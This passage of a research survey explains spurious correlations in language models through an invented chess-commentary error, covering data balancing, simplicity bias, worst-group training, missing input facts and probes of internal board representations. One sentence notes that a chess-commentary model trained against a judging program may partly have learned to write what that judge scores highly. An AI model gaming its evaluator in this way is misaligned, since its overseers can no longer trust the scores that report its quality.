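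Taken far enough, balancing the training data removes what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the value alone, but together they determine it. If each combination of inputs occurred equally often with both values, there would be nothing left to learn. A fork in chess also combines two facts, that a piece attacks one target and that the same piece attacks another. Since every position that meets this condition is a fork, one could balance the combination only by labelling half the forks wrongly.

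Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People rely on defaults when they lack information. For example, they assume that someone who received a gift is pleased, although there are exceptions. A model trained on data in which gifts pleased people only half the time would not learn this default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers have reason to remove. They suggest adding examples with negation, sarcasm and other contexts that change meaning, and letting models decline to answer. To show why letting models decline would help, they gave a fine-tuned model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence could come from a favourable or an unfavourable review, but the model classified it as favourable with 99.99% confidence.

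The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious patterns and can improve generalisation. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program meant only to classify reviews may as well use the word "amazing". They apply their stricter standard to tests of whether a machine understands language. Neither position rules out adding counterexamples when a specific shortcut causes harm.

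Choosing that shortcut requires a way to tell harmful correlations from harmless ones. Eisenstein made up a small grammar for restaurant reviews, in which each sentence has a dish, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. Reviewers would have to like every dish equally and use negation in exactly half of their favourable sentences and half of their unfavourable ones for no word to predict praise. Nobody writes like this, so almost any real text will contain correlations. Even in such balanced data, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of a sentence. Eisenstein recommends focusing on correlations with words that do not affect the right answer, such as the name of the dish.

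The suspected chess shortcut, counting new attacks, fits neither category neatly because the count is relevant but not sufficient. A move that creates fewer than two new attacks cannot be a fork. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features of this kind from purely irrelevant ones and argues that they are more common in language tasks. A model would be worse at finding forks if it ignored the number of attacks, but it also needs to track which piece makes each attack.

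Practical experience also suggests that balancing is useful but unreliable. *When More is Less* (2023) examined models that learn to detect diseases from two hospitals' data. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model can use signs of that hospital as a clue to the disease. Balancing the data so that the disease was equally common in both sets often improved accuracy for the group of patients on which the model did worst. It did not always help, partly because the researchers had to discard data to balance the sets.

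### Data for large models

Unlike a dataset of labelled sentence pairs, the text used to pretrain a large language model is too large to inspect and edit. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, calls it impractical to identify a representative set of spurious correlations in such data. The study started from the models' errors instead. GPT-4o suggested which errors came from spurious correlations, and people checked its suggestions.

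Filtering pretraining data is possible when developers know what they want to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content token by token and found that this worked better on larger models. For their largest models, the effect on medical text was comparable to cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. But they wanted the models to lose a whole subject. Someone who wants a model to use the word "fork" correctly cannot delete every text about forks, and would need to find the texts in which the pattern and the concept differ.

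Other recent methods leave the pretraining data unchanged and intervene later. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that became politically slanted on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit, because the advice came disproportionately from the political right. Its method keeps the model from relying more on political slant during fine-tuning but preserves what it already knew about politics. As in Schwartz and Stanovsky's reasoning, the aim is to remove an unwanted association without removing useful knowledge. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, address associations that models acquire during pretraining. They split each prediction into two steps, and with only 100 training examples their models of about 3 billion parameters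 did better than larger ones on two reasoning tests. If such methods work more widely, changing the data may not be the best way to fix a shortcut, even when the data caused it.

### What the view predicts for the false fork

If the training data caused the model to call a discovered attack a fork, adding discovered attacks labelled as such in the comments should correct the error. In the invented collection, 800 more discovered attacks would bring the total for each kind of move to 900. The z for two new attacks would then fall to zero, and a model that relied only on the number of attacks would do no better than chance. The added comments would have to name the discovered attack, because praise alone would not correct the label.

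BERT learned a lot from rare counterexamples in MultiNLI, so fewer than 800 examples might be enough. But forks and discovered attacks are more like the questions about smart and dumb dogs, where the same elements appear in both and the answer depends on how they are combined. This suggests the model would need many examples, preferably in pairs that differ only in whether the second attack comes from the same piece.

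A fair experiment would also train a second model on the same number of additional positions without discovered attacks, to rule out a general benefit from more data. If only the first model stopped making the error, the result would support the data explanation. If both models kept making it, the cause would probably be something other than the training data.

Lee and colleagues could have started more simply, by searching their training examples for discovered attacks and reading what the players wrote. The data explanation requires that few of those comments use the right term. If thousands of them do, the model called the move a fork despite having plenty of counterexamples.

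## The view that the learning process is at fault

A model could read thousands of comments that correctly name discovered attacks and still rely on the number of attacks, if the data could separate the two rules but training settled on the one that is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues think both the data and the learning process matter. A dataset offers opportunities for shortcuts, and the way a network selects and combines features determines which ones it takes. They show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image classifiers label as an elephant. Texture is usually enough to identify the objects in standard image collections, so the networks largely ignore shape.

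The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons can't show whether the learning process is at fault, because its training pictures contained no counterexamples. A fair test needs data in which the harder feature predicts the correct label more often than the easy one does.

### Networks that ignore the better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data with features of differing simplicity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. Their simplest feature is a number that is above zero for all positive examples and below zero for all negative ones, so one cut separates the two classes. In a harder feature, the classes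 alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts.

The researchers' first dataset had 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands, and any one of them was enough to classify every example. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples. When they did this to the simple feature, the network did no better than chance. When they did it to all 49 harder features at once, its predictions stayed the same. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the harder ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the earlier network's failure to use them was not due to its size or the amount of data.

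Shah and colleagues found the same preference in four standard image networks. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had to tell the cars from the trucks by the photographs alone.

In both datasets the simple feature was always right, so a network lost nothing by relying on it. The researchers then made the simple feature right on only 95% of examples and combined it with seven-band features that were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Without the simple feature, they would have scored 100%. Trying different learning rates and other training settings did not help. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because the networks kept relying on the shortcut even though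 one example in 20 contradicted it.

The networks got between 98% and almost 100% of their training examples right, although the feature they relied on gave the right answer for only about 95%. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, which did not improve their accuracy on new examples.

The evidence for simplicity bias comes from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the bias holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far smaller than any language model. In chess, counting new attacks is probably easier than also checking whether the same piece makes both, but nobody has measured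 this for a commentary model.

Balancing the data may not remove the problem either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can do harm even when the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because one group was more complex for the model than another. Discovered attacks could be a more complex group of this kind.

### How an early feature slows a later one

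The usual explanation of this preference starts with the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the penalty. The optimiser adjusts a parameter more when its gradient is larger. With the cross-entropy penalty, each example pushes the model toward the right label with a force equal to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. The force is 0.5 when that probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99.

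In the invented collection of 900 forks and 100 discovered attacks, training would go as follows:

1. At first the model gives both labels even odds. Every position pushes with a force of 0.5, and all of them favour learning which piece makes each attack, because that feature separates the two labels.
2. The model learns the easier rule and gives "fork" a probability of 0.9 every time. Each fork now pushes with a force of 0.1 and each discovered attack with 0.9.
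3. The average push toward the intended concept is now 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, about a third of what it was.

With 990 forks and 10 discovered attacks, the push falls to 0.02.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in frequency, where the most common ones slow the learning of the rarest. The data and the learning process are therefore not fully separate explanations, since the mix of examples affects which features the network learns fastest. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network trained on two nearly identical arrangements of points on a plane. In the first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. In the second, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line was enough, and the network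 ignored the vertical position, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

Starvation alone would not stop a model from learning what a fork is. A push of 0.18 is weaker than one of 0.5, but it doesn't go away, and half of it comes from the 100 discovered attacks. Given enough time, the model should learn the concept unless it can lower the penalty on those positions another way. A large model can do so by memorising them, recognising each of the 100 by some incidental detail such as the exact placement of the pawns. Once it labels them all confidently, the push is gone.

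### Average loss and worst-group loss

Standard training minimises the average loss (the penalty), whichever examples it comes from. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss on an input x with the right answer y, the objective is

minimise over θ: E[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where E is the average over all examples. One alternative divides the examples into groups g and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

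minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g].

The choice matters for the fork data, where the groups are forks and discovered attacks. The table gives the average and worst-group errors of the two models from the earlier example.

| Model | Error on forks | Error on discovered attacks | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new attacks | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
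| Intended concept with random slips | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Only the worst-group error distinguishes the two models. The worst-group objective also changes what training rewards. Counting attacks cuts the average loss by about half, but it raises the loss on discovered attacks from 0.69 to 2.30. Under the worst-group objective, a model that can only count attacks can do no better than assign even odds, with a loss of 0.69 in both groups. Because the shortcut doesn't lower the worst-group loss, training still pushes the model toward the concept as strongly as it did at the start.

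Relying on a spurious pattern often helps a model meet the objective its developers set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a type of regression, there is a trade-off between the strength of a model's spurious correlations and its test loss, so relying on them can improve results on data like the training data. Developers who choose models by their scores on held-out data may therefore favour those that use such patterns.

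In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that the worst-group objective did not help large networks on its own. The networks could fit every training example, which brought the loss close to zero in every group, and they made errors only on new examples. The objective worked once the researchers also limited memorisation, either with a stronger than usual penalty on large parameter values or by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on a natural language inference task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

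The case for early stopping seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT's accuracy on counterexamples kept rising after its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs had levelled off. Stopping early may help when further training would only make the model memorise the counterexamples, and hurt when the model is still learning from them.

### Why extra weight can fail

A simpler remedy is to count each counterexample several times. In the fork data, weighting each discovered attack by nine would give both groups equal total influence. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this standard approach fails in overparameterised models, which are much larger than they need to be to fit all their training data. Enlarging such a model improved its average accuracy but could increase its errors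 on minority groups. Removing majority examples worked better than giving the minority more weight.

They attribute this to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible, which they analysed mathematically for linear models. In the fork data, suppose a model misjudges which piece makes each attack in 15% of positions. It has to memorise those 150 positions if it relies on the concept, but only the 100 discovered attacks if it relies on the shortcut of counting attacks. A weight of nine doesn't change either number. But if the developers keep only 100 of the forks, the model has to memorise 30 positions with the concept and still 100 with the shortcut.

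The result also depends on how noisy each feature is. If the model misjudged only 5% of positions when using the concept, it would have 50 to memorise, and the concept would require less memorisation than the spurious feature from the start. Sagawa and colleagues identify the relative size of the groups and the strength of the spurious signal as the two properties of the data that matter most. Their remedy would discard 800 of the 1,000 positions here, and they describe a tension between using very large models and using all the data.

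### A concept with too little weight

A model that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the intended concept, although the argument so far has assumed that it did not. A neural network computes features in successive layers, and its last layer scores each answer with a weighted sum of the final features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes training a network in the ordinary way, then retraining only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The rationale is that the network already learns the intended features well enough in ordinary training.

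Suppose a chess network's final features include A, which is 1 when a move creates two new attacks, and C, which is +1 when one piece makes both attacks and −1 when two pieces do. Ordinary training gives A a weight of 3 and C a weight of 1, and the network writes "fork" when the total is positive. A fork scores 3 + 1 = 4 and a discovered attack scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the network labels both as forks. Retraining on positions with two new attacks, balanced between forks and discovered attacks, can reduce A's weight to zero because A no longer helps distinguish them. Forks then score 1 and discovered attacks −1, so the network labels both correctly without having learned a new feature.

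If C were missing, retraining the last layer could not have produced these labels. Success on new counterexamples is therefore evidence that the network had already computed something close to the concept. This complicates the argument from simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues proved for a simple network that the parameters connected to the harder feature barely move from their random starting values, which would leave the last layer little information about that feature. The effect may be weaker on natural data, or the network may have learned the harder feature in earlier training on other data. In either case the learning process is still at fault for the weights, but retraining the last layer takes much less computation than training a new model.

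Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and examined why it works in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Developers also need to know which pattern to balance before they can build a balanced set. For forks, a chess program could sort the positions automatically, but in medicine the pattern may be unknown.

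### Two experiments from 2026

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately created a spurious pattern. They kept only favourable restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and unfavourable ones that did not, which removed every counterexample. They fine-tuned open language models on about 2,000 of these reviews to rate sentiment, then tested them on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Excluding runs in which fine-tuning failed to teach the pattern, the models followed it on an average of 40.3% of the test reviews.

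Nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured sentiment over ambiance, so 40.3% is lower than one might expect. The models had probably learned to recognise praise during pretraining and kept that ability through fine-tuning. If so, the intended concept and the shortcut competed within the same model, as in the chess example with features A and C.

The researchers then applied consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers. In most of the seven methods they tested, the model answers new prompts and then trains on a selection or revision of its own answers, without anyone checking whether these are right. The shortcut became weaker in 86 of 173 runs, as expected from chance. Two methods train the model to respond alike to paired prompts. One lowered the average by 13.2 points and the other raised it by 9.5, but neither result was statistically significant. Ten runs with 70-billion-parameter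 models looked better, with an average drop of 25.5 points, but Africa and Mani call these exploratory because they trained each configuration only once. Overall, more training did not reliably help when the labels came from a model that already used the shortcut.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, corrected a language model's answers as it produced them, without changing its parameters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Changing a single gender word changed the answer in 25.1% of cases, and the rate ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension.

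The method applies the model's output step to the intermediate results at each layer to see which answer the model favours there. If an early layer and the last one favour the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, the method strengthens that preference. If both favour yes but the preference has not grown much, the method pushes the model toward no. It leaves other answers unchanged. The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong.

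The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell to 21.5% overall and to 38.0% for hypertension, though it rose for two of the 16 diseases. The method is not given the gender word to look for, yet it corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and only 4.9% of those that did not. To check whether the gender-dependent errors were simply easier to correct, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer toward the right one with equal force. This corrected 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others, so ease of correction does not explain the difference.

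In most of the errors where the preference grew across layers, the layers favoured the right answer but the model wrote another. At least in those cases, the model had useful information that it left out of its answer, which fits the idea of a concept with too little weight. The experiment does not show how training produced that imbalance. It also covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions with a fixed set of answers, so the method in its present form would not work on chess commentary.

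### A test on the chess model

If the learning process caused the false fork, adding a few correctly named discovered attacks to the training comments may not fix it. If they made up ten of 1,000 positions, a model that had already learned to count attacks would get a push of only 0.02 toward the concept. The actual push could be even smaller, because a commentary model's loss covers every word of a comment, and "fork" is only one of them.

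Giving the ten positions extra weight would restore the push, but a large model could memorise them quickly, so the developers would also have to limit memorisation, for example with early stopping. Discarding forks until the groups were equal would leave 20 positions, too few to learn much from.

To test this view, researchers could train two copies of the commentary model on the same comments, one with the average loss and the other with the worst-group objective and a limit on memorisation. A program could sort the positions into groups by comparing the attacks before and after each move. If only the second copy stopped mislabelling discovered attacks as forks in new positions, that would show that the data contained enough counterexamples and ordinary training failed to use them.

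A test that needs less computation would keep the original model and retrain only the last-layer weights for the word "fork", using a few hundred forks and as many discovered attacks. This resembles a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which researchers have used on game-playing models. If the retrained model labelled new positions correctly, the original model already represented which piece made each attack. If it failed, the original model had probably not computed this from the attack list, or had lost the information before the last layer.

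## The view that the model lacks the facts it describes

A better mix of examples and a better training objective help only if the input contains what the model needs. Suppose the model's input in the invented chess example showed which pieces a move newly attacks, but not which pieces attack them. A fork of king and bishop would then look the same as a discovered check that also attacks a bishop, and no model could do better than the shortcut with that input. Adding discovered attacks until both kinds of move were equally common would lead the model to give the two even odds.

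The same holds for any missing fact. If x is the input and z is a fact that decides the right word w but does not appear in x, the best possible prediction is

p(w | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(w | x, z),

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. In other words, the model does best by writing whatever people usually write in cases that look like this one. Those people knew z and wrote with confidence, so the model's text will sound equally confident. On this view, habitual phrasing is what training rewards when the deciding fact is missing, and only a change to the input or to the task can stop it.

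### Bender and Koller's argument and the main reply

Bender and Koller make the most general version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as the observable side of language, such as letters on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because its training data contains only form.

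In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can pass for that person in small talk. But when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

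Piantadosi and Hill gave the main reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They hold that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Chess fits their argument because someone who has never seen a board could learn from books that a fork needs one attacker and two targets, and could reason correctly with that definition.

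The reply concerns what words mean, but a commentary model also has to get particular facts right. Knowing the definition of a fork is not enough to tell whether a rook attacks a king in a particular game. So one can agree with Piantadosi and Hill and still expect a model to make things up about a position it is not given. Lee and colleagues trained such a model for comparison, the one that wrote "Forking my king and rook" when Black attacked nothing. It was in much the same situation as the octopus. Their full model received the board along with each comment. Bender and Koller accept that data linking text to something outside it could make meaning learnable, so their argument does not directly apply to the full model.

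### Errors about things the input left out

The more specific claim is that a model makes errors where its input lacks information. Lee and colleagues observed this in many of their model's reasoning errors. Early in the second game they printed, the model wrote that a black knight on f6 would attack White's queen, which was on d1, far out of the knight's reach. It also wrote that after the same knight move "white's knight has no where to run", although the white knight on f3 could move to five squares.

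The lists in the input left out legal moves and future attacks, but both can be worked out from the position. Finding where a knight can go takes only the piece list and the rules of chess, while finding a forced checkmate also takes a search through the opponent's replies. A model that cannot derive these facts does nearly as badly as one that lacks them, but the remedy may be different. Lee and colleagues suggest adding richer tags, such as the number of moves to mate, or teaching the model to reason about chess without harming its fluency.

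Their observation about gaps in the input rests on reading examples. Supporting it properly would require comparing the error rate for claims that the input settles with the rate for claims that it does not. Some claims that the input did not settle were correct, such as the recommended bishop retreat in the Ruy Lopez, so missing facts do not always lead to errors.

### Supplying the facts

Researchers working on chess commentary have tried to close these gaps since the beginning. Jhamtani and colleagues converted each position into hand-built features, including the attacks in progress, and trained a small language model to write from them. The model could do little with this information, judging by its comments on the twelve positions that Lee and colleagues printed. When asked about the quality of the move, it wrote "A good move" nine times, including for both moves that Leela rated as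 mistakes.

Some comments in the training data had no basis in the position. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019), which used the same collection, left out the category of general comments because they are usually about the players or the tournament. A model trained on such comments could only have learned to invent these details.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, supplied facts at a higher level. They argue that an engine's output is hard for a language model to interpret, and that concepts such as king safety can connect the two. One of their concepts is the passed pawn, a pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the last row. Their system works as follows:

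1. An older engine, Stockfish 8, scores 200,000 positions on each concept. The top 5% serve as positive examples and the bottom 5% as negative ones.
2. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate these examples using the internal activations of Leela.
3. For a new move, the system computes every concept's score before and after the move. The concepts whose scores change most get priority.
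4. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives the position, the engine's evaluation, the priority concepts and a list of attacks, and writes the comment.

The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average. They may do worse on ordinary positions, because the examples came from the two extremes.

Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments from five sources on 50 moves. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Completeness measures whether a comment covers everything important about the move.

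| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players on gameknot.com | 0.62 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The extra information clearly helped GPT-4o, and the concepts helped more than the engine's evaluation. If only the full system received the list of attacks, some of that gain came from the list. The 2018 model scored highest on correctness by saying very little. The website's players scored only 0.62, so a model that imitates them perfectly would still make many false statements.

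The judges also marked why comments were wrong, and could choose more than one reason.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or nonexistent piece | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Tactics or immediate advantage | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Position or long-term advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Evaluation of the move or position | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

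The first two rates fell, as expected if the model had lacked the facts. The last row is a problem for this view because evaluation errors did not become rarer, even though the prompt included the engine's evaluation. GPT-4o may have misread or ignored the number, or the judges may have disagreed with the engine.

A simpler test by Kim and colleagues shows that supplying a missing fact can help a model but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They gave language models 1,000 chess puzzles in which one move delivers checkmate. GPT-4o solved 56.4% of them without help, 73.6% when told that a mate in one existed, and 98.2% when the prompt contained a chess engine's best move. ChessGPT, a model trained on chess texts, solved only 56.3% even when the prompt contained that move.

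### What gets lost in text

A text summary of a chess engine's output may leave out too much, because the engine's internal activations contain far more than the short list of moves and scores that a language model usually receives. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model to consult a version of the chess engine Leela. Both copies received the engine's top moves as text, with probabilities and estimated values. One also received 32 vectors that a small network computed from the engine's activations.

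On commentary, a judging program scored the text-only copy 0.40 and the copy with the vectors 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the vectors removed most of the advantage across the tasks, so the copy was using their contents and not just the extra computation they allowed. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because the training reward for each task was based on its evaluation metric, so each copy may partly have learned to write what the judging program scores highly.

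In a separate study, 12 skilled players preferred the commentary from the copy with the vectors in 72.2% of 180 judgments, which supports the result. That copy's lead was larger for insight than for accuracy, and Harini S I and colleagues describe the two copies' factual accuracy as comparable. Text seems to preserve what is happening on the board reasonably well but to lose more of why a move is strong. Reporting a fork that isn't there is a mistake about what is happening on the board, so richer engine output would probably not have been the main remedy.

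### Teaching the model to work out the facts

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* follows the other suggestion, to train the model to derive the facts. It first compares two ways to write a chess position. The standard notation, FEN, describes each row in a few characters, using digits to count empty squares. The row "2N2N2" has two empty squares, a white knight, two empty squares, another white knight and two empty squares. The alternative is a text diagram of eight rows with a dot for every empty square.

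A fact can be present in a model's input and still be almost useless to it. Diagrams and FEN contain the same facts about the pieces, but Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly wrote out the position after a given move 47.4% of the time with diagrams and 3.9% of the time with FEN. Fine-tuning on this task in FEN raised the score to 61.3%. Training the model instead to convert FEN into a diagram, make the move and convert the result back raised it to 91.2%, although the input and the required output were the same.

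The method adds training tasks whose answers a chess program can generate automatically. Its main task is to find the best move in 100,000 positions. To these the researchers add 200,000 examples in which the model predicts the position after a move or names a legal move. The model trains on everything together by minimising

L = L(best move) + Σ λᵢ · L(added task i),

where L is the loss and each weight λᵢ is 1. Simpler added tasks, such as counting pieces, helped less than tasks about how moves change the board.

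The researchers tested whether this also improves commentary by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, with and without the earlier training, on about 5,000 annotations from books and online sources. A language model with access to chess software then checked the individual claims in Qwen3-8B's comments on 50 test examples.

| Training before the commentary stage | FEN: correct claims | FEN: error rate | Diagrams: correct claims | Diagrams: error rate |
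|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning at all | 20.1% | 61.5% | 17.1% | 56.6% |
| Commentary only | 33.7% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| Best moves and board tasks in FEN | 50.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 35.7% |
| Best moves and board tasks in diagrams | 44.0% | 36.3% | 51.0% | 27.9% |

The earlier training helped most when it used the same format as the commentary. That training combined the board tasks with practice at finding good moves, so the table does not show how much the board tasks contributed on their own. Fifty is also a small number of examples.

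The kinds of errors also changed. Fine-tuning on commentary greatly reduced mistakes about where pieces stood and about tactics, such as nonexistent threats. The researchers credit the commentary stage because the reduction occurred with and without the earlier training. Models whose earlier training used diagrams produced illegal sequences of moves more often than the original model did. They also wrote longer continuations, which gave them more opportunities to lose track of the board.

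### Scans the model never saw

Chess models can in principle compute most of what they need from the position, but programs that write reports on chest X-rays sometimes need facts that can't be computed from the image. A radiologist often compares a new X-ray with an earlier one and writes that the heart is "unchanged". A program that receives only the new image can't make that comparison, but it learns from reports full of such comparisons.

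Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, traced the habit to the real reports that such programs draw on. They searched about 227,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, for 18 words that typically signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous". At least one occurred in 76.3% of the reports. This figure overstates the share with real comparisons, since "change" also appears in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine". Three existing programs all produced comparisons without having seen an earlier scan. One of them, CXR-RePaiR, selected whole reports or sentences from a stock of real ones, so an invented comparison could be a true sentence about a different patient.

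Balancing the data would not solve this problem. If half the training reports contained comparisons and the image did not indicate whether an earlier scan existed, a program that matched its training data would add comparisons to half its reports. Developers can instead give the program the earlier scan or stop asking it to write about one.

Ramesh and colleagues rewrote 103 reports by hand to remove the comparisons, then used these rewrites to train a language model that marks each word to keep or remove. The model cut the number of signal words across the whole collection from 259,376 to 82,074. They then retrained a modified CXR-RePaiR on the cleaned reports, and its output became slightly more similar to reference reports. However, experts had removed comparisons from the reference reports too, so a program that stopped making comparisons would have gained some similarity without describing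 the image any better.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes a program, RadTex, that referred to earlier reports in 43.0% of the reports it generated. The researchers deleted the sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the program, which reduced the invented references by 99.8%. The same pattern-matching tool chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards, so any wording it missed would have been neither deleted nor counted. Even so, a reduction this large is strong evidence that the invented references came from the training reports.

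Deleting the comparisons caused a 4.0% drop in a measure of how accurately the reports identified diseases, possibly because comparisons often carry other information. Ramesh and colleagues point out that "heart size is stable" should be rewritten as a statement about the heart's present size, because deleting the sentence loses the finding.

The radiology results also support the view that the data is at fault, since the researchers fixed the problem by editing the training reports. The two explanations are compatible here because the reports contained claims that the images could not support, and training rewarded the program for making them anyway.

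### The false fork had its facts in the input

The discovered check that Lee and colleagues' model called a fork is a different case, because the attack list gave the attacker of each target. To reject the label, the model only had to compare the attackers in two entries, and did not need to know which attacks were new or what would happen next.

The comments about the queen in the line of fire and the connected queen fit the missing-facts view better, because the input did not list the attacks before the move or which pieces protect each other. The model could have derived both from the squares of the pieces and the moves of the game, but this would have taken more work than for the fork.

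The only part of the view that could still apply to the fork is that the model may have been unable to use the list. This is plausible because the model got the location of a piece wrong in at least one case in five even though the input contained it. Researchers could check by training a second copy of the model on attack lists that name the targets but replace every attacker with the same symbol, and by removing the other information about the position from both copies' inputs. If the two copies called discovered attacks forks equally often, the first was not using the attackers' names. If the second copy did so much more often, the first was using the names at least some of the time, and its mistake on this move would need another explanation.

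## Whether models hold the concept or only its correlates

A model that calls a discovered check a fork may never have computed which piece makes each attack, or it may have computed this and written "fork" anyway. Its comments look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined what models compute internally. Much of this work uses models that learn a board game from lists of moves, because a program can calculate the true position after every move and compare it with what the model's activations contain.

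Some researchers believe that a model that predicts board-game moves builds an internal board, meaning that its activations record what stands on each square and the model uses this record to make its predictions. Others believe that it combines many local rules, each for particular squares and situations. Together these rules work like an internal board in ordinary games but can fail in unusual ones.

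### How probes and edits work

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many games, record its activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict some fact from them, such as what stands on e4. The model itself does not change. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can therefore do more computation of its own.

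A probe can score highly on a fact that the model does not use. The activations may contain only a record of the moves, from which a powerful probe computes the board. Researchers partly control for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The activations may also contain a fact that does not affect the model's output. For example, a commentary model that receives a list of attacks may write "fork" whenever there are two new attacks, regardless of which pieces are attacking. A probe would still find the attackers' names if the model carried them through its layers.

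To test whether the model uses a fact, researchers change the activations until the probe's reading changes, for example from a pawn on a square to an empty square. They then let the model finish its computation and check whether its output fits the altered board.

### The evidence for an internal board

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Knowing a disc's colour therefore requires following the effects of many moves.

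Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input consisted only of the names of the squares played, without a board or rules. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top predicted move was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games cannot explain why its moves were legal.

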